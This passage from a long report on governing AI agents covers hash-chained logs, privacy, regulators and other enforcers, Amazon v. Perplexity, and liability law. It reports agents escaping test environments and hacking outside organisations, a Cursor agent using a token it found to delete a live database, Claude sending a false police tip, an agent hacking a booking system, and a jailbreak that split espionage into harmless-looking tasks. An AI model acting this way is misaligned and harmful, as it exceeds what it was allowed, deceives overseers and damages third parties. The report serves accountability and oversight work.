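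But if the shop sent the original final hash, e95d, to its bank or auditor that morning, the two codes won't match. The bank or auditor doesn't need to hold the log, so the customers' details can stay with the shop. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries it covers since the shop sent it. Later entries are unprotected until the shop sends another hash, so a shop that sends one every evening can still rewrite the current day's entries in the afternoon.

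The chain doesn't prove that the log was complete. If the software never recorded the third refund, the first two entries would still form a valid chain ending in b40a. An auditor could discover the omission by comparing the log with the payment company's records, which would show three payments. An action that leaves no trace in anyone else's system is much harder to find.

The chain also doesn't prove that the entries are true. If the agent's model writes "customer supplied a photograph" when there was no photograph, the chain preserves the false statement just as it would a true one. It is therefore better for the payment system to record payments and the policy engine to record rule checks, preferably with their own signatures. The model can still record its reasons, but a reader should treat them as the model's account.

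In this case the log is unaltered, complete and true, but it records three permitted refunds, and someone has to add them up to see the problem.

### Privacy, cost and gatekeeping

As people delegate more to agents, records of agent activity reveal more about their users' lives. A full log of Jack Luo's OpenClaw agent, for example, could include his messages and his prospective dates. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because much of their activity passes through a few companies. South and colleagues point out that, with authenticated delegation, an identity provider that handles every sign-in could also track which services a person's agent visits.

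Designers can reduce this risk without giving up records. A regulator might routinely receive only totals, and see an identifiable person's log only after showing a specific need. People can use a different pseudonym for each service, or credentials that reveal only one fact, such as that a real person is responsible for the agent. Deleting an entry from a hash chain at a customer's request breaks the chain, so the shop can store personal details in a separate file and include in the chain only a hash of the details combined with a secret random number, which prevents anyone from guessing the details from the hash. The shop can then delete the file and the random number without breaking the chain.

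*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to its owner only when there is a reason to. An investigator gives the agent a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, and the agent's vendor searches its records for that text to find the owner. In tests where nobody tried to evade them, simple canaries were detected almost perfectly. For evasive owners, the paper proposes canaries based on meaning, which survive paraphrasing and are hard to filter out without spoiling the agent's work. No one has to register beforehand or constantly identify themselves. But the vendor has to cooperate, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home may have no vendor with records to search.

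Cost is a weaker objection for a business like the shop. If each of its 100 daily requests produced ten one-kilobyte log entries, a year's log would take up about 365 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Complete prompts would need more space, but the main expense is reading the log. Anthropic had to search roughly 481 million transcripts for serious incidents, and even a small shop needs someone who knows what to look for. Chan and colleagues recommend matching the amount of detail to the risk, so the shop might record every payment in full and keep only a summary of conversations that didn't lead to one.

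Identifiers can also create gatekeepers. If banks and large websites turn away agents without an approved ID, whoever grants approval decides which agents are useful. A bank could most easily accept agents only from a few big vendors, and people who run OpenClaw on their own computers would then have to switch to one of those agents or do without. The vendors might also demand far more data than anyone needs. This danger seems at least as serious as the anonymity IDs are meant to remove, because people could find it very hard to leave a dominant vendor.

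Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt as a possible model. This non-profit automatically issues free certificates to websites, which has helped make encrypted connections common. A similar body could issue agent IDs to anyone who proves control of an agent. Such an ID would show that the same agent had returned, but not who its operator was or whether the operator was honest. That would be enough for reading a web page, but a bank asked to move money would also need to know whose money it was and who had authorised the transfer.

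## Who can enforce the rules, and by what means?

Regulators can demand internal records and impose heavy penalties, but they usually take months or years. An agent platform, a website or a bank can cut an agent off within minutes, though it sees only its own part of what the agent did and may act for business reasons. The best-known official investigations of 2026 concern model developers. A shop whose refund agent misbehaves would more likely hear first from a customer, its bank or its platform than from a regulator.

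| Enforcer | Whom it can act against | What it can see | What it can do | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Developers of general-purpose models | Documents and models it demands | Restrict a model, fine its developer | Months |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Developers and operators | Records it subpoenas | Sue, obtain binding orders | Months to years |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Businesses that deal with consumers | Complaints, records it demands | Order changes, fine the business | Months to years |
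| Platform or model developer | Its own customers | Requests sent through its service | Suspend an account | Minutes to days |
| Website or bank | Agents that visit it | Activity on its own service | Block the agent | Seconds to days |
| Certifier | Companies that apply | What the applicant shows it | Refuse or withdraw a certificate | Weeks to months |
| Insurer | Its policyholders | Applications and claims | Raise the price, exclude the risk | Usually at renewal |

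### The European Commission and the model developers

The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind inside most agents. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, request access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Next Web reported that the unit with these powers has 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure for staff working on AI safety.

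The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who wrote it and represents model developers as a lawyer, had found the supervisors very cooperative until then. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on someone else's model. These channels could give the office facts that a developer would rather leave out of its reply to a request.

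In October, the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents over the summer in which agents from both companies got out of test environments and hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Euronews broke the story in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The AI Office's requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October, the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission.

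By early December, formal investigations seemed likely but had not begun. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that they could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, so roughly five months will have passed before a formal investigation opens, and any fine would come later.

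### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission may not have the power to punish either company, because the Act exempts some research. Under Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before a company puts it on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers concluded in October that the Act did not cover them.

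One reply is that a company can put a system into service without selling it. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The exemption for testing may therefore end when a developer gives its European staff an unreleased agent for everyday work. Pistillo would still exempt earlier tests, and systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. The argument has a gap, because the definition covers AI systems, while the Commission's new powers concern general-purpose models. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, a group that tests advanced models, treats the whole question as open.

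The facts of the OpenAI case could support arguments for or against the exemption. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the intrusion. A model that never left the research department is the best candidate for the exemption, but the case for exempting this one weakens if OpenAI's staff also relied on it for other work. Andrš warns companies not to assume that anything kept in-house is out of scope.

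The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. An agent that accidentally reaches the open internet and breaks into a company's servers fits that description poorly, even though it is in the real world in the ordinary sense.

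The Commission's most promising route is to ask whether the company properly assessed the danger of an escape, rather than whether the test itself was lawful. Once a model falls under the Act's rules on systemic risk, its developer must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, including during development. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter described this theory to Bloomberg. It should work best for models already on the market when the tests took place. For a model that the developer never released, the Commission would still have to show that the Act applies at all.

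If the exemption prevails, the companies' research must still comply with other EU law, such as data protection. But the AI Office would have no authority during the period when a developer knows least about what its model can do.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against both developers and operators, because the US ban on unfair or deceptive practices covers nearly every kind of business. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. A subpoena gives investigators access to records that no customer could obtain, though it isn't an accusation. The FTC generally can't fine a company for first breaching the ban, so it seeks an order and can then pursue penalties if the company violates that order.

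*Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, speaking at a Reuters event on 25 September, objected to describing agents as actors that "break loose" with wills of their own. He regards them as tools. He said that when companies claimed their systems had escaped human control, the audit trail later showed that the systems had done what they were told. The FTC can already act against businesses that fail to disclose data breaches, and Ferguson suggested that it might use the same power against AI developers. His remarks did not create a rule.

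They do suggest that an FTC investigator would look first at the instructions and the activity log. That would work well against a shop that told its agent to refuse refunds for faulty kettles, but less well against one that set a target for lower refunds and left the method to the agent, since experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that people ask for more cheating when they don't have to spell it out. Ferguson's account also fits some incidents poorly. Anthropic had neither asked Claude to send the Philadelphia police a false tip nor forbidden it, so the instructions alone do little to establish responsibility.

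### Who would investigate the shop?

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models don't cover the shop, because it hasn't developed one. National authorities will enforce most of the AI Act's duties for deployers, but the main duties don't apply until December 2027. The Commission says its thinking on how to regulate agents is only preliminary, although it has invited bids for technical help that includes evaluating the safety of agents.

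In Britain, the CMA is the public body most likely to enforce the rules against the shop. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can decide that a business has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover, without first going to court. That limit is higher than the AI Act's 3% and applies to businesses of any size. The Information Commission has comparable powers over personal data, so it could act if the agent showed one customer another customer's orders.

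Neither regulator watches refunds as they happen. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, there is no payment for a bank to notice, so complaints may be the only outside sign of the error. If the agent turns away 19 customers a month and most of them give up, the CMA may never hear of it. To find such errors without waiting for complaints, a regulator could send test customers with cracked kettles, much as New York's comptroller placed test calls about hiring tools.

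In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from faulty models. Joshi and colleagues note that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, although each bank remains responsible for governing whatever the guidance leaves out. Supervisors can still criticise a bank's agent, but they have no agreed standard to judge it against.

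### Suspension by a platform

A platform or model developer can act faster than a regulator. It can see the requests that pass through its service, and it can suspend an operator's account under its contract without proving that the operator broke the law. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a group using Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations. Over ten days it banned the group's accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

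The same case shows how a platform can miss an attack. The attackers split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, and they told the model it was doing legitimate security testing. They had broken into a few of their targets before Anthropic stopped them. To spot such a campaign, a platform has to connect requests across a session or several accounts. The shop has the same problem with its three refunds of $180.

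Platforms are also unlikely to look hard for every kind of breach. Attacks on outsiders embarrass a model developer, but a shop that quietly refuses valid refunds pays its bills and causes the platform no trouble. Suspension can be too harsh, because if a platform closes the shop's account by mistake, honest customers will wait for their money until someone answers the appeal.

Self-hosted agents weaken this kind of enforcement. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, so there may be no agent platform that can suspend the owner. If the owner has connected it to a commercial model, the model's developer can close that account, but the owner can connect a different model. If the owner runs a downloaded model at home, there is no account to close. Enforcement then depends on the services the agent tries to use. In Jack Luo's case, for example, the dating site MoltMatch was in the best position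 to remove the profile his agent had made.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Websites can try to keep agents out with technical barriers, terms of use or lawsuits. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the assistant entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts at their direction, allegedly without identifying itself as an agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. Amazon argued that this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

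On 9 March 2026, a district court found that Amazon would probably win its case against Perplexity. It held that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation, even if the customer had given permission. The court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the full case, that barred Perplexity's agents from the protected parts of Amazon's site. It also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered the case.

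On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Its reasoning depends on how the assistant works, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes from the opinion:

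1. The user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser on the user's computer follows them.

EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On* explains that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon with Perplexity's help, and that Perplexity itself probably doesn't. The digital rights group EFF, which had argued this in a brief, welcomed the decision as technically sensible. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

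The ruling is narrower than those celebrating it suggest. Retail Insight Network reports that the court confined it to the facts then before it and set no wider principles about agents or liability under other laws. Some vendors run the agent's browser on their own servers, which do contact the website directly, and a court could treat those vendors differently. The decision doesn't require Amazon to serve the assistant. Amazon can still try to block it by technical means, but for now it can't use the anti-hacking law to do so.

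On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). These decisions concern only the temporary ban. The lawsuit continues, as Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted after the August ruling, so Amazon could still win with better evidence or another legal argument.

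Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertising, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Perplexity benefits if people believe this, but Amazon's conflict of interest is real, because adverts are unlikely to sway an agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle. Amazon's complaint that Perplexity's assistant hid its identity also has some force, since a site can't set conditions for agents it can't recognise. A useful test of whether a site is protecting its customers or its business would be whether it admits rival agents that identify themselves and accept the same security conditions as its own. If it refuses them all, security is probably not its only reason.

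Sites can most easily block agents that identify themselves, but blocking all of them gives their developers a reason to make them imitate ordinary browsers. Six of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index already did this.

### Banks that refuse agents

Banks have a stronger case for keeping agents out, because money transferred by mistake can be hard to recover. In October 2026 several large American banks restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. *Banks are locking out AI Agents* (Beliūnas, 2026) names JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that agents had entered accounts, and sometimes tried to make transactions, against the banks' policies. The banks feared unauthorised payments, security failures and disputes over who must bear a loss, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks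 Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026).

A bank sees much more than most websites do. It knows the customer's usual payments and can stop an unusual one before the money leaves, even if it can't tell whether a person or an agent sent the order. But it can't see what the customer told the agent, so it may block a payment the customer wanted.

The banks have interests besides security. Beliūnas reports that some of the banks blocking agents are also helping to design an official way for Meta's agents to connect. That could produce a safer connection, with proper limits and credentials, but it could also turn the banks into gatekeepers that favour the largest vendors. Customers would be better protected if banks published the security conditions for access and applied them to every agent. A regulator could require this without forcing banks to accept agents that fail the conditions.

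### Certifiers and insurers

A certifier has no power over companies that don't apply, but a large customer might refuse to buy an agent without a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, developed a certification standard for them called AIUC-1. The standard lists objectives that an auditor can check, such as control B006, "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". Joshi and colleagues observe that such standards don't specify how a company should enforce those objectives while the agent runs.

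That freedom makes a certificate hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor visits the shop before it has adopted a daily limit. The shop can show that its policy engine blocks every refund above $200, and the auditor might reasonably accept this as a control on unauthorised payments. The agent could still pay out $540 by splitting it into three refunds. A buyer would learn more from the list of attacks the auditor tried than from the certificate. The certificate can also go out of date when a supplier replaces the model, since Li and colleagues found that some newer models broke rules much more often than their predecessors.

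Companies usually pay the certifiers that assess them, so a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one. In an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that pollution auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and aware that someone might repeat their measurements reported far more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. Auditing software differs from measuring pollution, but a similar arrangement could work for agents. An industry fund could pay the auditors, and a second team could repeat a sample of their tests.

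Insurers have a better reason to care whether the controls work, because they pay when the controls fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 customers a year each trick the shop's agent into three $180 refunds in one day. A daily limit of $200 per customer would cut the yearly loss from $6,480 to $2,160. An insurer that covered this loss could charge the shop up to $4,320 less a year for adopting the limit, giving the shop a financial reason to do so even if no regulator asked.

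Insurance can help enforce the rules only if insurers can estimate the losses. Agents have a short claims history, and their failures may not be independent. If a thousand shops rent agents built on one model, the same trick could work on all of them at once. Insurers may respond by excluding the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional general liability clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. An operator whose policy has such a clause bears the loss itself, which may make it more careful, but it loses an insurer that might have checked its controls beforehand.

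## Who is answerable when an agent does harm?

A business that uses an agent usually has to answer to its own customers for what the agent does, and it can't avoid liability by blaming the software. Strangers whom the agent harms are in a weaker position, because they generally have to prove that someone was careless, and most of the evidence is on the other side's computers. Making the model developer pay is harder still, because the developer has no contract with the injured person and its contract with the operator often puts the risk on the operator.

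An injured person can try four main legal routes.

| Route | Test | Does fault matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Did the defendant break a promise to the claimant? | Usually not |
| Negligence | Did the defendant fail to take reasonable care, and did this cause foreseeable harm? | Yes |
| Vicarious liability | Did someone commit a wrong while working for the defendant? | The worker's does, the employer's doesn't |
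| Product liability | Did a defective product cause the harm? | Not in the EU, sometimes in the US |

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The answer was wrong, and it linked to a page with the correct rule, which didn't allow claims after travel. The airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

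Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Similarly, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

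Moffatt is a narrow decision, though lawyers often cite it as if it had settled who answers for an agent. The tribunal's rulings don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and it succeeded because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence.

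The shop would have no such defence against the owner of the cracked kettle. It owes her a refund under the contract of sale and consumer law, however carefully it tested the agent.

### Contracts made by software

An agent can also create new obligations. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to electronic records without a person's review. Under the act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. So if the refund agent accepts a return and promises $45, the shop can't object that no employee approved it.

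The federal E-Sign Act also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. This was easy to show for the ordering systems of the 1990s, which did what their owners had configured them to do. It is less clear when a customer tells her assistant to "replace the kettle" and the assistant orders ten. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 lets people undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program, but it wasn't designed for mistakes made by their own program.

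Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. Whether the buyers could plead a mistake depended on what the seller knew. Because the law does not treat a program as having knowledge, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing it. It found no intent to exploit a mistake, and held that the exchange had broken its contract by cancelling the trades. That method suits a program with fixed instructions, but it would be much less useful for an agent told to "get the best price", because no programmer would have chosen the price in advance.

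The operator's contract with the agent's vendor determines who bears many of the remaining losses. If a customer tricks the agent into issuing three $180 refunds, the shop can try to recover the money from the customer, but a claim against the vendor depends on what the vendor promised. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, complains that developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the underlying model. The complaint is fair, though software companies were limiting their liability this way long before agents existed. These clauses don't bind people outside the contract, so a stranger whom the agent harms can still sue the vendor for negligence.

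### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable harm. Whether an operator breached that duty would probably depend on how it chose, tested and supervised the agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects negligence to become the main kind of claim because it is flexible. The firm also expects claims that vendors failed to warn operators about an agent's limitations.

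Nobody yet knows exactly what reasonable care requires. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the norms are still forming. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

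Research could help courts decide what the standard requires. The conference paper *Position* proposes using existing studies of AI systems to identify which harms are foreseeable and which precautions are reasonable. For example, once several companies have published warnings about agents that split a payment to stay under a limit, an operator will find it harder to defend a limit that checks each payment separately. An operator might also struggle to cite an approval button as a safeguard if its own records showed that staff clicked it without reading what they were approving.

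Causation is difficult to prove because a model's reasoning is hard to inspect. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to examine that reasoning. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The inference is easy because everyone agrees that a car must stop at a red light. It would also work for an agent that deletes a customer's account unasked, but not for one that rejects a loan application for reasons that might have been sound.

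### Vicarious liability and agency law

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If courts applied this rule to software agents, claimants wouldn't have to find a flaw in the shop's testing. But the rule requires a worker who has committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. Agency law, the older body of rules for people who act on behalf of others, is hard to apply to software for a similar reason. The standard American definition, which *Governing AI Agents* quotes, requires the agent to consent to act for the principal. A program can't consent, and American legal authorities have traditionally treated programs as tools of whoever uses them.

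A court could still proceed by analogy, as Lior proposed in 2020, by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a wrong and whether the act was part of the job. Suppose the refund agent shows one customer another's address. A careless clerk could do that in the course of ordinary work, so the shop should pay. Now suppose the agent breaks into a courier's computer to find a missing parcel. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who goes off on private business, but an agent has none, and finding parcels is what the shop wanted. The analogy would therefore tend to make operators liable for more of what their agents do than of what their employees do.

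In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt uses agency law more broadly, as a source of principles for designing and regulating agents. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open which sites the agent may use, when it must report back and whether it may pass work to others. Agency law has dealt with all these questions for human agents, through rules on loyalty, delegation, implied limits to authority and the duty to inform the principal.

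Kolt also stresses that the comparison has limits, because the incentives and penalties that control people may not work on software. An agent has no savings for a court to seize, for example. Agency law is therefore a better guide to how an agent should behave than to who pays when it misbehaves. Kolt concludes that governing agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability.

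### Product liability

A new EU directive on product liability covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for damage from a defect even if they weren't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court can take into account that a system continues to learn after it is sold.

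The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Manufacturers keep some defences, notably that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

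But the directive covers individuals only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the kettle owner couldn't use it to recover her $45. A company couldn't use it either if an agent deleted its live database. An operator that only uses an agent isn't its manufacturer, though it can become one by substantially modifying the product.

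People who run free software at home may get little help from the directive, which excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If OpenClaw, the free agent that Jack Luo used, deleted a European user's family photographs, the user might have no claim over OpenClaw itself. To claim against the company that sold the model, the user would have to show that the problem was a defect in the model, rather than the user having given the agent too much access.

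In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have kept the requirement of fault but let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone harmed by a careless operator therefore still depends mainly on national negligence rules, which differ between member states.

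American product liability comes mostly from state law, and courts have often doubted whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would settle this by letting individuals sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and other product liability claims. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), operators could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer is available and solvent. Dismissing operators would simplify lawsuits but could give them less reason to be careful.

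### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can control it and predict what it will do. If the machine develops its own behaviour, he argued, nobody has enough control to deserve the blame, and the machine can't deserve it either.

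The usual answer is that someone always chose to deploy the agent. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running a Claude model hit a credentials problem at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, argues that in such cases the people who gave the agent its instructions and powers, and who hold the records of what it did, will have to answer for the harm. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, report that a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics reaches a similar conclusion for civil lawsuits, that an agent's autonomy alone should not create a gap in liability.

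This reply is convincing about compensation, which doesn't require anyone to deserve blame. The law already makes employers pay for mistakes they neither made nor could have predicted, because they chose to run the business and profit from it. The same reasoning covers an operator that saves money by using an agent.

The reply is less convincing about blame. Choosing to use an agent isn't wrong in itself, and a person who took every sensible precaution hasn't done wrong merely because the agent failed. It's also unclear from the reply which choice matters. At PocketOS, someone gave the agent its task and someone left a powerful token where it could find it, while other companies had built the coding tool and trained the model. Several people's choices contributed, and each could plausibly blame the others.

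The clearest gap is in criminal law. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person. American hacking law requires proof of intent, which the user might not have had. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

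Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by blaming the AI. The law doesn't make defendants strictly liable. The claimant must still prove the case, and a defendant can argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault.

AB 316 also doesn't set out how to divide liability among companies. If the shop's agent asks a courier's agent for help and the two together leak a customer's address, neither company can blame the software, but each can still blame the other. Srinivasan (2026) suggests three ways to assign liability. Each company could be liable for the full amount, each could pay in proportion to its fault, or courts could presume that the developer of the agent that coordinated the work is primarily responsible. Srinivasan adds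 that this would require a record of each handoff and identifiers that link agents to their developers, since a court needs to connect companies to the harm before it can divide fault among them.

### When it pays to skip a precaution

Even a clear rule fails if the defendant can't pay. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing a stranger a $1 million loss, and a $30,000 precaution would cut the chance to 5%. The operator is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for the harm however careful it was, but it has only $400,000 to lose.

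```
saving to society       = (10% − 5%) × $1,000,000 = $50,000
saving to the operator  = (10% − 5%) × $400,000   = $20,000
cost of the precaution                            = $30,000
```

The precaution costs $30,000 and is worth $50,000 to society. But it would save the operator only $20,000, so the operator skips it. Higher damages wouldn't change that decision, because the operator can't lose more than it has. The precaution would pay for itself only if the operator had more than $600,000 at stake.

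Under a negligence rule, even this poorly funded operator should take the precaution. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By that test the operator is liable only if it skips the precaution, so spending $30,000 removes an expected bill of $40,000 (10% of $400,000).

That result depends on victims being able to prove what the operator did. If only half of them could, the expected bill would fall to $20,000, and the operator would skip the precaution again. The precaution would be worthwhile only if victims succeeded in more than 75% of cases. Reliable activity logs can therefore influence an operator's behaviour even if nobody reads them until a lawsuit.

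| Rule | Operator's expected cost without the precaution | With it | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, operator can pay $1 million | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, operator has $400,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Negligence, operator has $400,000, victims can always prove it | $40,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, operator has $400,000, half of victims can prove it | $20,000 | $30,000 | No |
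| Strict liability with compulsory insurance for $1 million | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |

Negligence has a cost for victims, however. If the operator takes the precaution and the loss happens anyway, the victim gets nothing.

Insurance could fix both problems, provided it is compulsory and the insurer can check whether the operator has taken the precaution. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium to cover the full $1 million loss would be $100,000 without the precaution and $50,000 with it. The operator would then spend $30,000 on the precaution to save $50,000 on the premium, and the victim could collect the whole loss. If the insurer couldn't tell who had taken the precaution, it would charge everyone the same, and the operator would save $30,000 by skipping it.

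The operator wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily. Insurance and the precaution would cost it $80,000, compared with an expected $40,000 if it did neither and risked bankruptcy. Some operators would probably close if the law required insurance. That would be the right outcome for an agent that is profitable only because strangers bear most of the risk, but the requirement would also shut out small businesses that insurers don't know how to assess.

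Shared liability is another solution. Suppose the victim can collect from the model developer whatever the operator can't pay, up to $600,000. The precaution then saves the developer an expected $30,000 and the operator $20,000, so they have a reason to split its cost. If the developer took $15,000 off its fee for operators that adopt the precaution, both would be better off. This stops working if the developer's share of the liability is too small. If the developer were liable for only $100,000, it would save $5,000, and the combined saving of $25,000 wouldn't cover the precaution.

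The developer would also have to check whether thousands of operators had taken the precaution, and checking could easily cost more than the saving on small accounts. The developer might instead refuse to serve risky customers, or build the precaution into the model or platform for everyone.

### Who should pay?

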